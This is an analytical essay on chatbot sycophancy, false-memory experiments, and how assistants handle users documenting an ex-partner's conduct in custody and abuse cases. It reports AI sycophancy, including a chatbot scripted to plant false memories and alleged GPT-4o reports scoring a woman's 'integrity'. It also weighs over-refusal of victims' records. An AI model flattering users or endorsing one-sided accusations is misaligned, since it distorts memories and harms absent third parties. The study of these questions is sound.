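Among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk also got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. This fits the finding that people trust an agreeable chatbot more, and it comes from real users who didn't know anyone was studying the question.

The 8% measures the potential for harm, and the researchers found signs of actual harm far less often. Claude Opus 4.5 assigned the ratings on a four-step scale. The researchers report that over 95% of its ratings fell within one step of a human's, but a one-step error can turn a mild case into a moderate one, and the 8% depends on that boundary. Like the chatbot, the rating model had read only the user's account. If Claude told a woman that her husband was abusive, the conversation could not show whether Claude had distorted her beliefs or correctly recognised what was happening to her.

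### What a chatbot can do to a witness's memory

None of the sycophancy experiments tested memory, and a person can feel more certain about a quarrel without remembering it differently. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested memory with a crime that every participant had watched. The team included Elizabeth Loftus, the psychologist who showed in the 1970s that the wording of a question can change what witnesses report.

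The researchers showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery at a shop. One group took a memory test immediately afterward. The others first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which assumed something false. One of these was whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

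One of these groups answered the questions in a written survey, and another answered them in a chat with a chatbot that followed a fixed script. The last group talked to a chatbot that used a language model to respond to each answer, with instructions to agree with the person and reinforce what they said. If someone said yes to the question about the camera, the chatbot might tell them they were correct, add that the camera had probably recorded the robbers' vehicle, and praise their attention to detail.

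Everyone took the memory test that day and again a week later. These are the shares of the five false details that participants remembered as real:

| Group | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions beforehand | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The agreeable chatbot's 36.4% means that its users had an average of 1.82 false memories out of five. Parts of the paper incorrectly describe it as the share of participants who were misled. On the same day, the chatbot users had more than three times as many false memories as the group asked no questions. A week later they had 1.8 times as many, because the group asked no questions had developed more false memories in the meantime. The chatbot users were still more confident in their false memories than that group.

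The comparison between the two chatbots is the useful one for Ana. Both asked the same misleading questions, so the extra ten percentage points of false memories on the first day came from the replies. When a chatbot told people that a wrong answer was right and added a few details, they became more likely to remember something that hadn't happened. The scripted chatbot wasn't significantly worse than the written survey, so the chat format by itself had no clear effect.

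The researchers in this experiment deliberately tried to mislead people by writing false details and instructing the chatbot to support them. An ordinary assistant isn't trying to plant any, but it knows less about 3 March than Ana does, and it can still guess. If it asked "Did he drive the children home like that?", it would be assuming both that Ben was drunk and that he had come by car. Ana might later remember a car even if she hadn't seen how he left.

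*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Chan, Loftus and others, 2025) reports a similar result from a later experiment. In it, 180 people read an article, and some of them then discussed it with a chatbot that slipped in false details. The chatbot produced more false memories than a misleading written summary did. This chatbot was also instructed to mislead, so the experiment shows what a chatbot can do to memory, but not how often ordinary ones do it.

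### A note from the same day and a story retold for months

Retelling a story can change how a person remembers it, even without any false suggestion from outside. In experiments published in 2000, Barbara Tversky and Elizabeth Marsh had people read a story, write a slanted letter about one of its characters, and later try to remember the original. The slant of the letter affected how much they remembered and which way their mistakes went, because writing it had made them practise the slanted version.

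Ana does something similar each time she complains to a chatbot about Ben. She picks the details that support the complaint, so she rehearses them more than the ones she leaves out. Unlike a letter, the chatbot replies. Once it has written "This is a pattern of coercive control", she may describe the next late handover as part of that pattern, and the chatbot will treat her description as confirmation. If the product carries facts between conversations, it may carry the label forward too. After a few months, the label has appeared dozens of times, though neither of them has introduced any new evidence for it.

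Ana may also forget where a detail came from. People often remember a detail better than its source, so she could remember Ben driving home drunk without remembering that the chatbot first raised it as a question.

A note that Ana wrote on the evening of 3 March avoids most of this. She had little time to forget, which is why the hearsay exception for recorded recollection favours such notes, and she hadn't yet told the story to anyone who might respond to it. The note doesn't stop her memory from changing afterwards, but it gives her and the judge something to compare the later memory with.

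Line A can serve as such a note even though she typed it into a chatbot, if it came before any reply about that evening. What she typed in June is much less independent. So the time of each message and its place in the conversation matter more than whether she wrote in an app or on paper.

One advantage of the log over months of talking to a friend is that it preserves every version of the story. Suppose Ana wrote "smelled of drink" in March, "he was drunk" in April and "he's always drunk at handovers" in June. A judge reading all three can see how the claim grew and check whether a chatbot's reply came just before each change.

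A same-day note can also be wrong, and a later account can be more accurate. People who live with a controlling partner often don't recognise a pattern while it is happening. A woman may write "he was a bit grumpy about my phone" in March and understand only in June, perhaps after a chatbot explained the idea, that he had been checking it every night. Using a new word for it in June doesn't mean she invented the phone checks. Ben's lawyer should have to point to a fact that changed between accounts, such as a smell in one becoming slurred speech in the next, and not just to a new label for the same facts.

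### From the experiments to a custody case

The 10% drop in people's willingness to repair conflicts came from experiments on much smaller disputes than lawsuits or custody battles. It is reasonable to infer that agreeable chatbots also make parents less willing to settle, because settling usually requires a parent to concede something, and people who feel completely in the right seldom want to. But a parent in litigation also has a lawyer, legal bills and a court date, and any of these could easily matter more than a chatbot.

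Chatbots may also calm some disputes by softening the messages people send, as the divorce lawyer Jill Seiferth believes. Ana could send Ben politer messages while becoming more convinced that he is to blame. No experiment has measured both effects together.

The memory findings are harder to apply from the laboratory to the courtroom. Chan's participants spent a couple of minutes watching strangers rob a shop and talked to a chatbot once. Ana lived through the events she describes, which may make the central facts harder to distort and suggests a smaller effect than in the laboratory. But she has also discussed them far more often and cares much more about the result, which suggests a larger one. There is no good way to work out from the published numbers which difference would matter more.

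An expert could therefore tell a judge that leading questions and agreeable replies can create false memories, and that people are confident in some of those memories. The expert couldn't say from this research that Ana's memory of the drink is false, or how likely it is to be false. Evidence for that would have to come from her own case, mainly from what she typed on 3 March and what the chatbot had said before she typed it.

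Researchers could test how much a chatbot changes a person's account of an event when nobody has told it to mislead, and they wouldn't need to wait for a lawsuit. They could stage and record a mildly annoying event for volunteers, then have half of them write about it once in a diary while the others discuss it with an ordinary chatbot every week for three months. They could then compare both groups' memories with the recording.

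## How an assistant should help a user document another person's conduct

A note Ana writes on the evening of an incident with Ben is usually better evidence than a story she has retold for months, so it is useful for an assistant to help her write one promptly. But the assistant is then also helping one side build a case. Ben can't correct the note, and the assistant can't tell whether Ana is afraid of him or trying to intimidate him.

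### Who needs a record

Abuse at home often has no witnesses, so the victim's own notes may be most of the evidence. Someone whose manager makes a crude remark each week will struggle to prove it a year later without dates. Notes can also decide a claim for unpaid wages. In *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery Co.* (1946), the US Supreme Court held that when an employer hasn't kept proper records of hours, workers need only enough evidence to support a reasonable inference about the time they worked, which the employer must then rebut. A cleaner who typed her start and finish times into her phone every night may have enough evidence.

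An assistant can also make a frightening legal case easier to follow. Ruth, an abuse survivor interviewed by Fast Company Middle East, asked ChatGPT to explain terms she didn't understand in her husband's court filings.

Ben's interests overlap with Ana's more than one might expect, because an accurate record protects him if he has done nothing wrong, and if he has, he has no good claim to an inaccurate one. Their interests conflict mainly over what Ana leaves out, how she labels his behaviour and how she gets her information. An assistant can be careful about all three without deciding who is telling the truth.

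### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. It ranks its rules, so users can change some defaults but can't override "root" rules. Under one root rule in the October 2025 text, a model must not answer requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if the information is online. An assistant that applied this rule alone might refuse to help with Ana's log, which is full of private information about Ben.

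Under another root rule, the model should summarise, translate or reformat material that users supply when they ask, without adding prohibited content. In OpenAI's example, a user uploads an alumni directory and gets a list of names and phone numbers. By the same logic, an assistant can put Ana's notes about Ben in date order, but it shouldn't search for his new address.

Ben has less protection against insults. The rule against gratuitous abuse of individuals is only a default, so Ana could ask for a version of the log that mocks him, as long as it broke no other rule. That is reasonable for a joke between friends, but in a document for a judge it would mostly hurt Ana, and the assistant should tell her so.

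OpenAI also tells its models to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous, to refuse when a user reveals an illicit purpose, and never to decide whether to refuse by questioning a user about intent. The last rule is sensible because an abuser would give the right answer. OpenAI admits that its products don't yet fully follow the document, and has since revised it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on 18 August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. A request such as "Write up how Ben controls me" contains a premise that the assistant can't check.

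The companies also publish rules for users. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid harassment, defamation and attempts to compromise other people's privacy, including by aggregating or profiling their private information without authorisation. Read literally, the privacy rule could cover a woman who lists the threats her husband has sent her, since he is unlikely to have authorised the list. Another clause forbids classifying people by their social behaviour or personal traits, which could cover anyone who asks whether an ex is a narcissist.

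Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans compiling a dossier on someone only if the purpose is to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them. This wording suits the situation better, because it doesn't cover a log for a protective order. But the same policy forbids monitoring a person's communications without consent, including by analysing previously collected data. A strict reader could apply that to two years of Ben's texts to Ana. Neither company can have meant to stop people from organising records of threats they have received, but both should say plainly that this is allowed.

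A victim's log can look like a dossier on the abuser. The *Sample Technology-Facilitated Violence Log* from BCSTH, an association of women's shelters in British Columbia, has spaces for the abuser's name, home and work addresses, phone numbers and online accounts. An assistant that judged the request only by its appearance would refuse to help a victim fill in the form.

### Safety before the first entry

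The US National Network to End Domestic Violence warns that some abusers become more controlling or violent when they learn that a victim is documenting the abuse. Where Ana keeps the log can therefore matter more than how well she writes it. If Ben can open her phone, a conversation titled "Incidents with Ben" could put her in danger long before a lawyer asks for it.

When a user seems frightened of the person she describes, the assistant should first ask whether anyone else can open her device or account. It doesn't need to ask this of someone complaining about a neighbour's dog. If someone else has access, the assistant can suggest using a friend's device or a library computer, and contacting a domestic violence advocate who can help her plan. It shouldn't simply tell her to change every password, because a sudden lockout may alert the person she fears. WomensLaw's *Abuse Using Technology*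 suggests a cloud storage account for people whose phones aren't safe, but this only helps if the person she fears can't get into that account too.

Most people should keep the log itself outside the chat, in a notebook, an ordinary document or an app made for the purpose, such as NNEDV's DocuSAFE, which lets survivors log incidents with photos, screenshots and video. This separates the record of what happened on 3 March from four months of Ana's worries and the chatbot's replies to them. Ben's lawyer can still ask for a notebook as easily as a conversation, and Ana must still keep the original conversation if a court case looks likely.

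### How to write an entry

An assistant should let the user write down what happened before commenting on it. Leading questions and agreeable replies can create false memories, as Chan's robbery experiment showed, so the assistant should ask open questions such as "What happened next?" and "What did he say?" rather than leading ones such as "Was he drunk?" It should also keep the user's wording, because if it edits the sentences, the other person's lawyer can argue that the chatbot wrote the record.

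Each entry needs the date, the time, the place, what the other person did or said, and who else was there. NNEDV also recommends recording the technology the abuser seems to have used and the details of any police officer who took a report. WomensLaw advises people to record what they did themselves, if anything, which is where the plate belongs in Ana's log.

Quoting a person's exact words is better than describing what they said. If a user writes "He said, 'You'll be sorry,'" a judge can decide whether that was a threat, rather than having to trust the user's interpretation that "he threatened me." A user who can't remember the exact words should write "something like" before the quote.

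She should also separate what she saw, heard or smelled from what she concluded. For example, she can record "I smelled alcohol" as an observation and put her guess, "I think he'd been in the pub", on its own line with her reason. She can include her feelings too, since she knows them firsthand. In a protective order case, it may matter a great deal that she was frightened.

Ana should keep the original messages and photographs as well as the log. A screenshot of a threatening text should show Ben's phone number, because Ana could have typed any contact name. She should keep threatening emails in her inbox, because NNEDV warns that forwarded copies lose the technical information that can help identify the sender. She also mustn't alter the evidence, even to improve it. WomensLaw gives the example of an unsigned threat, to which the victim can't add the abuser's name even if she knows he wrote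 it. An assistant shouldn't offer to "clean up" a screenshot, because editing it would damage it as evidence.

Keeping original abusive messages on a phone is unpleasant. WomensLaw suggests silencing the sender's notifications or sending the sender's emails straight to a separate folder, so that the user can keep the messages without reading them.

The hardest advice to follow is to include facts that help the other person. The checklists from NNEDV and WomensLaw don't ask for this. One serious objection is that abusive people are often kind between incidents, so a judge who reads a log full of pleasant afternoons could conclude that nothing was wrong. Victims also have no duty to act as neutral investigators.

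A narrower rule avoids most of that problem. Ana should include facts in Ben's favor if they concern the incident she is describing, such as a text in which he warned her he'd be late. If she is counting something, such as cancelled visits, she should also count the times it didn't happen. She doesn't need to record every Sunday that went well. Following the rule also helps her case, since Ben has the text and will produce it if she doesn't.

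If she has something to add later, she should put it under a new date and leave the old text unchanged. "Added 5 March: Joan told me today that she smelled it too" shows when she learned this and from whom. Adding the same fact to the 3 March entry would make a true record look doctored.

Diagnoses should stay out of the log. If Ana asks what coercive control means, the assistant should explain it, because the idea may help her recognise danger and find the right support. But in an entry, "he checked my phone at 11 p.m. and asked who Daniel was" is much more useful than any label. NNEDV also advises people to document only relevant information, since the abuser may see it or a court may receive it as evidence.

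### Line A, written well and badly

Line A read "Ben was forty minutes late on 3 March and smelled of drink." It is a decent note, but it leaves out when he was due and how close she stood to him. Written in anger, it might have looked like this:

> Ben turned up drunk AGAIN, almost an hour late as usual. He's an alcoholic and he doesn't care about the kids. This is coercive control.

With a few open questions from an assistant, Ana might have written this:

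> Tuesday 3 March, written at 7:05 p.m. The handover was at my front door, and we had agreed by text on 6:15. Ben texted at 6:20 that he was running late. He arrived with the children at 6:55 by the hall clock. I was about two feet from him and smelled alcohol on his breath. His speech sounded normal. I didn't see him drink or see how he got here. He said, "Sorry, the traffic was awful." I said sharply, "You could have rung." Joan from next door was at her gate. He left at about 7:00.

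The angry version of the entry would help Ben's lawyer. Courts often let an ordinary witness say that someone seemed drunk, but she has to explain what she noticed, and this entry doesn't record what Ana noticed. The parents' own texts and the clock contradict "almost an hour." Ben's lawyer could ask how many times "as usual" means, and "alcoholic" would need support from an expert. Since the words are Ana's, Ben could put the entry into evidence himself to show that she exaggerates.

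The careful version is still hearsay if Ana offers it to prove that Ben had been drinking, but it is more likely than Line A to qualify for an exception, because it shows that she wrote it five minutes after he left and it includes clock times that she might honestly forget. It also identifies a neighbour her lawyer could call as a witness, though the neighbour may not have noticed anything.

Ana's notes help Ben too. The smell of alcohol shows that he had drunk something but not how much, and his normal speech and warning text both count in his favour. A judge might decide that nothing much happened that evening, but would be more likely to believe Ana about a worse evening because these notes were fair to him.

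### Requests to refuse

In June, Ana asks the assistant to write diary entries for January to May as though she had kept them at the time. The assistant should refuse even if every incident happened, because the dates would be false and she might later swear to them. Anthropic forbids falsified documents, including employment records, so a worker's invented timesheets would clearly break its rules.

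The assistant can offer an honest alternative. In an example from OpenAI, a person wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The model declines and offers to help them appeal or contact the hospital. Similarly, the assistant could help Ana write an account dated June, using her texts, photos and calendar to establish when events happened and stating where she is unsure. Witnesses routinely give evidence from memory, though her account will carry less weight than a diary.

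The assistant should also refuse to help provoke an incident. If Ana asks what she could text Ben to make him "lose it" on the record, the answer might get her hurt. It would also produce poor evidence, because Ben can insist that the judge read the text that set him off. The assistant can instead help her write a dull message about Saturday's pick-up or choose a public place for the handover.

Secret surveillance is harder to define. NNEDV tells victims that they could record harassing phone calls if their state's law allows it, so an assistant shouldn't refuse a request just because it mentions recording. A workable rule is that the assistant can help Ana document what Ben does to her or in front of her, but not what she could learn only by getting into his accounts or devices or tracking his movements. It can help her save his voicemails, but it shouldn't help her read his email, hide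 a tracker in his car or plant a phone in their daughter's school bag.

That line matters more now that assistants can act on their own. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* forbids using agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over time, to track people's online activities without notice or consent. An agent that checked Ben's social media every hour would break that rule, even if all his posts were public. Some victims have an urgent reason to know where an abuser is. An advocate or the police can help with that, but a victim who tracks him herself may put herself in the danger she is trying to avoid.

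The assistant should refuse to help a user coach a child. In a 1995 experiment by Michelle Leichtman and Stephen Ceci, a man called Sam Stone briefly visited a nursery school and did nothing wrong. Researchers told some of the children before the visit that he was clumsy, and afterward asked them misleading questions over ten weeks. Many of these children later said that he had torn a book or dirtied a teddy bear. A parent who coaches a child to "tell the judge about Daddy's drinking" may leave the child unable to say what she really saw, and may ruin true evidence of abuse.

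If a child says something worrying without prompting, the assistant can help Ana write down the child's exact words and what Ana said just before them. Ana should then stop questioning the child and take the matter to someone trained to interview children. The assistant can also help Ana list the adult witnesses who were there, but it shouldn't write out what Joan is supposed to have noticed.

### When the abuser keeps the file

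The discussion so far has assumed that Ana is honest, or at least that her log does Ben no undeserved harm. *Weaponising AI* (2025), an episode of the Australian news podcast 7am, describes documents that did great harm. Madison Griffiths, a writer who reports on domestic violence, interviewed a woman called Molly whose former partner had sent her long documents made with ChatGPT, after giving it intimate details of their relationship and her medical history. The documents resembled a performance review, with Molly as the employee. They described her faults as symptoms and presented exercises for her as the only way to save the relationship. For a moment, Molly wondered whether this was reasonable.

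Griffiths read the documents, so the account doesn't rest on Molly's word alone. Other women told her similar stories, as did a psychologist who had seen the problem among her clients. This is good evidence that people do it, but not of how many do, because Griffiths went looking for such cases. Abusers also use newer devices to gather material. Family Law's *Emerging domestic abuse risks linked to wearable technology and AI, Refuge reports* (2026) says the British charity Refuge has seen a significant rise in cases involving AI and wearables such as smart glasses.

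Even if Molly's partner had told ChatGPT that he was just documenting her behaviour, an assistant could have noticed that his documents differed from an incident log. He wrote them for Molly to read, whereas a victim usually writes for a court, an employer or an advocate. He also judged her character and medical history instead of describing events, and he gave her tasks.

Another warning sign is that the user treats ordinary choices as misconduct. An entry saying that she came home at 11:40, wore the red dress and spent £60 may be accurate, but it still records one adult policing another. Caution also makes sense when a user seems to have another person's private messages without their knowledge, wants to send the file to that person's family or boss, or asks the assistant to score or diagnose them.

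None of these signs proves abuse. A frightened woman may look through her husband's phone, and many victims want a name for what is happening to them. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of every 1,000 people who ask for help with a log are abusers, and that a warning sign appears in 60% of the abusers' conversations and 10% of everyone else's. The sign would flag 30 abusers and 95 other people. If the assistant refused everyone flagged, about three-quarters of them would not be abusers, and some would be victims with no other source of help.

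When an assistant sees a warning sign, it should narrow its help. It can help the user record Tuesday's argument but decline to write a personality assessment of the partner, a list of the partner's friends or exercises for the partner to do. It can also ask who will read the document, because a log for a court and a letter to a spouse need different wording. Asking this is compatible with OpenAI's rule as long as the assistant uses the answer to shape the document, not to decide whether to refuse.

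If the user wants to control where his partner goes, the assistant should say plainly that this is harmful and offer help with his own behaviour. Legal Aid NSW tells parents that they can't use AI to commit domestic or family violence, and that the court can penalise them if they do.

Careful documentation makes this kind of abuse a little harder. Molly's partner would have had much less to send her if ChatGPT had recorded only dates, exact words and his own part in each argument. A patient abuser could still compile a misleading log from accurate entries, and an assistant that hears only his side can't reliably prevent that.

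### Warning users that others may read the log

Ana may not know that Ben could obtain her conversations. In *New OpenAI Court Order Raises Serious Concerns About AI Privacy and Safety* (2025), NNEDV said that survivors may believe deleted and temporary chats are private, and warned that logs could be used against them in court. The court has since lifted the preservation order that prompted the statement, but users can still make the same mistake.

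The main reason to warn a user that the other side may ask for her chats is fairness. A person with a good lawyer will hear this early on. If the assistant doesn't mention it, the people who go without the warning are largely those who can't afford a lawyer.

The case against warning users that their conversations may become evidence is that some will stop talking. Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that fewer people read Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism after the 2013 revelations about American government surveillance. Fear of government surveillance differs from fear of an ex-husband's lawyer, but the finding suggests that people avoid even lawful reading when they think someone may be watching. A user who stops talking to the assistant may not call a helpline instead.

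A warning could also make the evidence worse. Ana might not have typed "I lost my temper and threw a plate" if she had known Ben could read it, and a judge deciding where the children should live would then know less. She might also panic and delete the conversation, which could damage her case more than having thrown the plate. An abusive user would get the same warning and could be more careful about what he typed.

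On balance, an assistant should briefly warn users when they start making a record or first mention a lawyer, the police, a court or a complaint at work. Users are entitled to know who may read their words, and courts were able to decide disputes before chatbot conversations existed as evidence. Two sentences would be enough: "If this becomes a legal dispute, the other side may be able to get this conversation. Keep to what happened, and don't delete anything without asking a lawyer."

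If the user is in immediate danger, the assistant should deal with that first and wait until later to warn her that the chat log could be used as evidence. When it warns her, it should also mention someone she can talk to confidentially instead, such as a domestic violence advocate, since many American states protect those conversations by law.

The assistant should repeat the warning only when the risk changes, for example if the user pastes in an email from their lawyer or asks how to delete the chat. Users would soon ignore a notice under every reply. Legal Aid NSW tells parents not to upload documents containing a protected home address or medical records to an open AI tool, so the assistant should also warn the user if they attach one.

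The assistant must not promise Ana that a temporary or incognito chat will keep her safe. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer such chats, and The Washington Post reports that OpenAI deletes its version within 30 days. But the company may keep even those chats if the law requires it or if it has banned the account. A temporary chat is also a bad place to keep a log, because Ana would lose the only copy.

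### Exports and saved memory

Some problems with chat logs are easier to fix by changing the product than by changing what the assistant says. An export intended as evidence should show when the user wrote each message, every edited version, the replies she discarded and which model wrote each reply. It should also include any standing instructions and saved memory the chatbot was using that day. Ben could then see whether Line C was the first reply or the sixth. The company could also supply a hash so that others can check whether the file has been changed.

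A complete export also puts Ana at risk, because if Ben gets into her account, he can get everything in one file, including sentences she later reconsidered. The product should let her export one conversation or a range of dates, and visibly mark each place where she left something out. It should also ask for her password again before producing the file.

Privacy advice can conflict with the need for a full record. Legal Aid NSW tells parents to turn off a chatbot's history if they can, but also warns that the court may ask for evidence of how they used AI. A parent who has turned off the history may find it very hard to provide that evidence. Saving a private copy outside the chatbot before the history disappears would help both to protect privacy and to keep a record.

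Saved memory needs the most care, because it can turn an accusation into a background fact. A chatbot that stores "Ben is controlling" may treat that as true in every later conversation, even on unrelated topics. A better note would be "On 3 March, Ana said that Ben arrived late," with a link to the message and none of the chatbot's own conclusions. Ana should be able to see and correct these notes, and the product should keep the old versions for the export.

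The assistant's memory can also endanger her. If she and Ben still share a tablet, a reminder about her incident log could appear while he is using it. Companies should let users keep a conversation out of memory without deleting it, and an assistant should suggest that setting as soon as a user says she is afraid of the person she is writing about.

OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT may drop parts of a conversation that has grown too long, and that the user may not know which parts the model can still access. If Ana asks for a summary of the past four months, the assistant should state the dates its summary covers. Otherwise she may give her lawyer a summary that starts in April and so omits the late handover and the plate.

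## How an assistant should answer a user who wants confirmation

Ana most wants someone to say that she is right about Ben, and even a complete, dated summary may not do that. The assistant is available at midnight and has every message she has typed, so she asks it something like "Am I right?" or "Is he a narcissist?" Later, with a hearing coming up, she might type "You remember that I told you this in March, don't you?" or "Write a statement for the judge saying that you find him abusive."

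### Published rules on honesty and flattery

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells models to act as a "firm sounding board" and not to agree with users all the time. If a user states an opinion along with a question, the model may sympathise but shouldn't change its answer to match. The document also forbids white lies. In one example, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him. A model that says it is sure she will breaks the rule. OpenAI wants it to say that it can't predict her response, and then offer to help him rebuild trust.

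OpenAI also ranks possible answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. By this ranking, a hedged guess about Ben's character is better than no answer only if the guess is right, and the model cannot check that.

The rule against flattery is a default that users can change. Ana could put "always take my side" in her standing instructions, which is reasonable if she wants sympathy after a bad day. The rules are also only a goal, and the measured rates of agreement better show how models behave.

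Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should act, sets a similar standard. The version published in January 2026 rules out white lies and flattery, and calls for tact without dishonesty.

### Where support becomes sycophancy

An assistant could follow these rules without ever comforting anyone, but it would be useless to Ana. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for telling support from sycophancy. A reply is sycophantic only if the user has given a cue, such as a belief or a leading question; the reply moves towards that cue; and the move makes the reply less sound, for instance by leaving a doubtful assumption unexamined. Under this test, neither warmth alone nor agreement that the evidence supports is sycophantic.

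Suppose Ana writes, "Ben turns up late to frighten me." The assistant can reply, "That sounds exhausting." It should not reply, "He is clearly trying to frighten you," because nothing she has typed shows what he intended. It also should not reply, "Here is how to handle a man who wants to frighten you," which assumes she is right without saying so. Li and colleagues call this premise endorsement. It is easy to miss because the reply looks like practical help.

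The third condition is the hardest to apply because someone has to judge what a sound reply would have been, and two careful readers could disagree about how much Ana's messages support. The evidence that people can use the test comes from a pilot of 48 items, which the paper calls preliminary. But the test does rule out making the assistant colder as a solution, since a cold reply can accept a false premise as easily as a warm one.

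### "Am I right?"

Ana describes the handover on 3 March and adds, "I've told him he can't have the kids on Saturday. Am I right?" The assistant can't know how much Ben had drunk. It does know that a parent who cancels a visit in breach of a court order can get into serious trouble, and Ana may not have thought of that. A good reply answers the parts it can:

> Smelling alcohol on someone who has just been looking after your children is a good reason to worry. I can't tell how much he'd had. Is there a court order covering Saturdays? If there is, I'd talk to a lawyer before canceling, because breaking the order could count against you. What did Ben say when you told him?

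If the assistant instead told her she was absolutely right to protect her children, she might break the order and give Ben's lawyer something to use against her. Ben would lose a weekend with his children without anyone asking him about the drink.

The last question in the good reply brings Ben back into the conversation. In an exploratory analysis of their experiments, Cheng and colleagues found that the agreeable chatbot's replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's perspective. They suggest this may be why its users were less willing to make peace.

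*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) proposes that a model asked "Was I in the wrong?" could explain the case for both yes and no. That would suit a quarrel over a forgotten birthday, but here two balanced paragraphs would make the warning about the court order easy to miss.

Ana may still treat a plain "yes" as evidence. How much it proves depends on how often the chatbot also says yes to people who are wrong. Let *p* be the chance that a user is right before the chatbot replies, *a* the share of right users it agrees with, and *b* the share of wrong users it agrees with. After it agrees, the chance that the user is right is

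*pa* ÷ (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chatbot agrees with 95% of users who are right and 80% of those who are wrong. If 500 of 1,000 users are right, it agrees with 475 of them and with 400 of the users who are wrong. Only 475 of the 875 users it agrees with are right, so its agreement raises the chance that a user is right from 50% to about 54%.

The chatbot's disagreement is stronger evidence than its agreement. It disagrees with 25 users who are right and 100 who are wrong, so a user it contradicts has only a 20% chance of being right. If the company reduced *b*, the rate at which the chatbot agrees with users who are wrong, to 30%, its agreement would raise a user's chance of being right from 50% to 76%. A chatbot's agreement is strong evidence only if it often disagrees with users who are wrong.

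Asking more chatbots helps less than Ana might expect. If three chatbots each had these rates and made their mistakes independently, agreement from all three would bring the chance to about 63%. But their mistakes wouldn't be independent, because all three would be reading the same account.

### "Is he a narcissist?"

People use "narcissist" loosely to mean a selfish person, but narcissistic personality disorder is a diagnosis, and a clinician looks for a lasting pattern across many parts of a person's life. Ana's log covers only her side of one relationship as it was collapsing. OpenAI tells its models not to diagnose users who talk about their mental health, and an assistant has even less basis for diagnosing someone who isn't in the conversation.

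The assistant should say that it can't tell whether Ben has a disorder, explain the term in a sentence or two, and ask the user what he did that made her wonder. If he mocks her in front of the children, she can work out how to respond to that whether or not he has a disorder. If he threatens her, the assistant should turn to her safety.

If the assistant answers yes, Ana may stop negotiating with Ben over the school holidays because she now believes he can't change. Ben would also find the diagnosis harder to rebut than an accusation about a particular evening. He could produce someone who saw the handover, but anyone who believes the diagnosis can take his denial as another symptom.

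### The reports about Jane Doe

In her lawsuit against OpenAI, *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), Jane Doe says that her former boyfriend turned to GPT-4o after she ended the relationship. The complaint, which the law firm Edelson PC filed on 9 April, says the model produced dozens of psychological reports based entirely on his account.

One report gave him a "Final Integrity Score" of 96% and gave Doe 26%. Another scored her on twelve behavioural dimensions in "Strict Mode" and accused her of "covert psychological abuse". Several reports named a clinical-sounding citation style that doesn't exist. Doe had urged him to see a mental health professional, and one report described such efforts as "weaponized concern". In November 2025, she told OpenAI that he had sent her family, friends and managers an analysis that scored her 31.2 out of 120, which is also 26% but looks like a measurement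 because of the decimal point.

The man's own emails suggest that his persistence changed the chatbot's answers. He wrote to Doe that ChatGPT used to tell him he was "metabolically broken", but that after "thousands of hours" of his input it accepted his findings and scored him "a level 10 in sanity". Li and colleagues would call this change stance instability if pressure rather than better evidence caused it. But he is a poor witness to what changed the answers, because the complaint itself describes him as delusional and says he was found unfit to stand trial after his arrest in January 2026 on charges including bomb threats.

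These are all allegations. Edelson PC states in a footnote that Doe had no direct access to his chat logs, and that the complaint relies on the reports he sent her, his emails and changes in his behaviour. If the reports are genuine, they are good evidence of what people received, but much weaker evidence of how the text was produced, because he may have supplied the accusations or the score himself. The logs, which OpenAI had to give her lawyers, could settle that. Bloomberg Government reported that the judge who ordered this in April also said his account should stay blocked. Those were early orders to protect her and obtain evidence, not findings that ChatGPT did what she says.

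According to OpenAI's release notes, the company retired GPT-4o, the model in this case, from ChatGPT in February 2026, two months before Doe sued. But no model could have justified the score of 26%, however carefully it reasoned, because it did not have her account. An assistant asked for such a report should decline to score her, but can still talk to the man about the break-up.

### "You remember that I told you this in March, don't you?"

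Unlike a friend, a model relies on the software around it to recall March. That software saves notes or searches old conversations, and adds what it finds to the text the model reads before replying. If the search finds nothing, the model still reads Ana's question, which suggests an answer, so it may say "yes" without any record to support it.

The assistant should look for the original message, because a saved note may be its own paraphrase. If it finds Line A, it could reply:

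> I found a message from 3 March at 9:14 p.m.: "Ben was forty minutes late on 3 March and smelled of drink." It shows what you wrote that evening, but I can't confirm what happened at the door.

If the assistant finds only a note, it should say so and quote the note. If it finds nothing, it should say so and suggest that the user search or export her history. OpenAI's August 2026 update to the *Model Spec* added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", which is especially relevant here.

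Even the original message is evidence only of what Ana typed, not of what Ben did. If she told the assistant the same thing in April and June, it has several records of her account but no account from anyone else who was there.

The exact wording matters because Ana's question may have changed the story. If she asks, "You remember I told you he was drunk?", and the assistant says yes, it gives her the impression that a second witness supports the stronger version. If she repeats that version under oath and Ben's lawyer reads out Line A, she will look dishonest, though she may only have trusted the chatbot. If nobody has the log, Ben has to answer a claim she never made in March.

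Long conversations can also make the assistant more agreeable. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* argues that companies can influence this through how they design memory, and suggests letting users limit how far a chatbot adapts to them. To answer a question about the past, the assistant needs Ana's old messages, but it doesn't need a note that she likes reassurance.

### "Write a statement for the judge saying that you find him abusive"

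A statement in the assistant's name would contain only Ana's account and a conclusion drawn from it, presented as though somebody independent had looked into the matter. The assistant should turn the request down briefly and offer something she can use:

> I can't write that, because everything I know about Ben came from you. A judge will want to hear what you saw. If your court allows it, I can help you put your own account in order, starting with 3 March.

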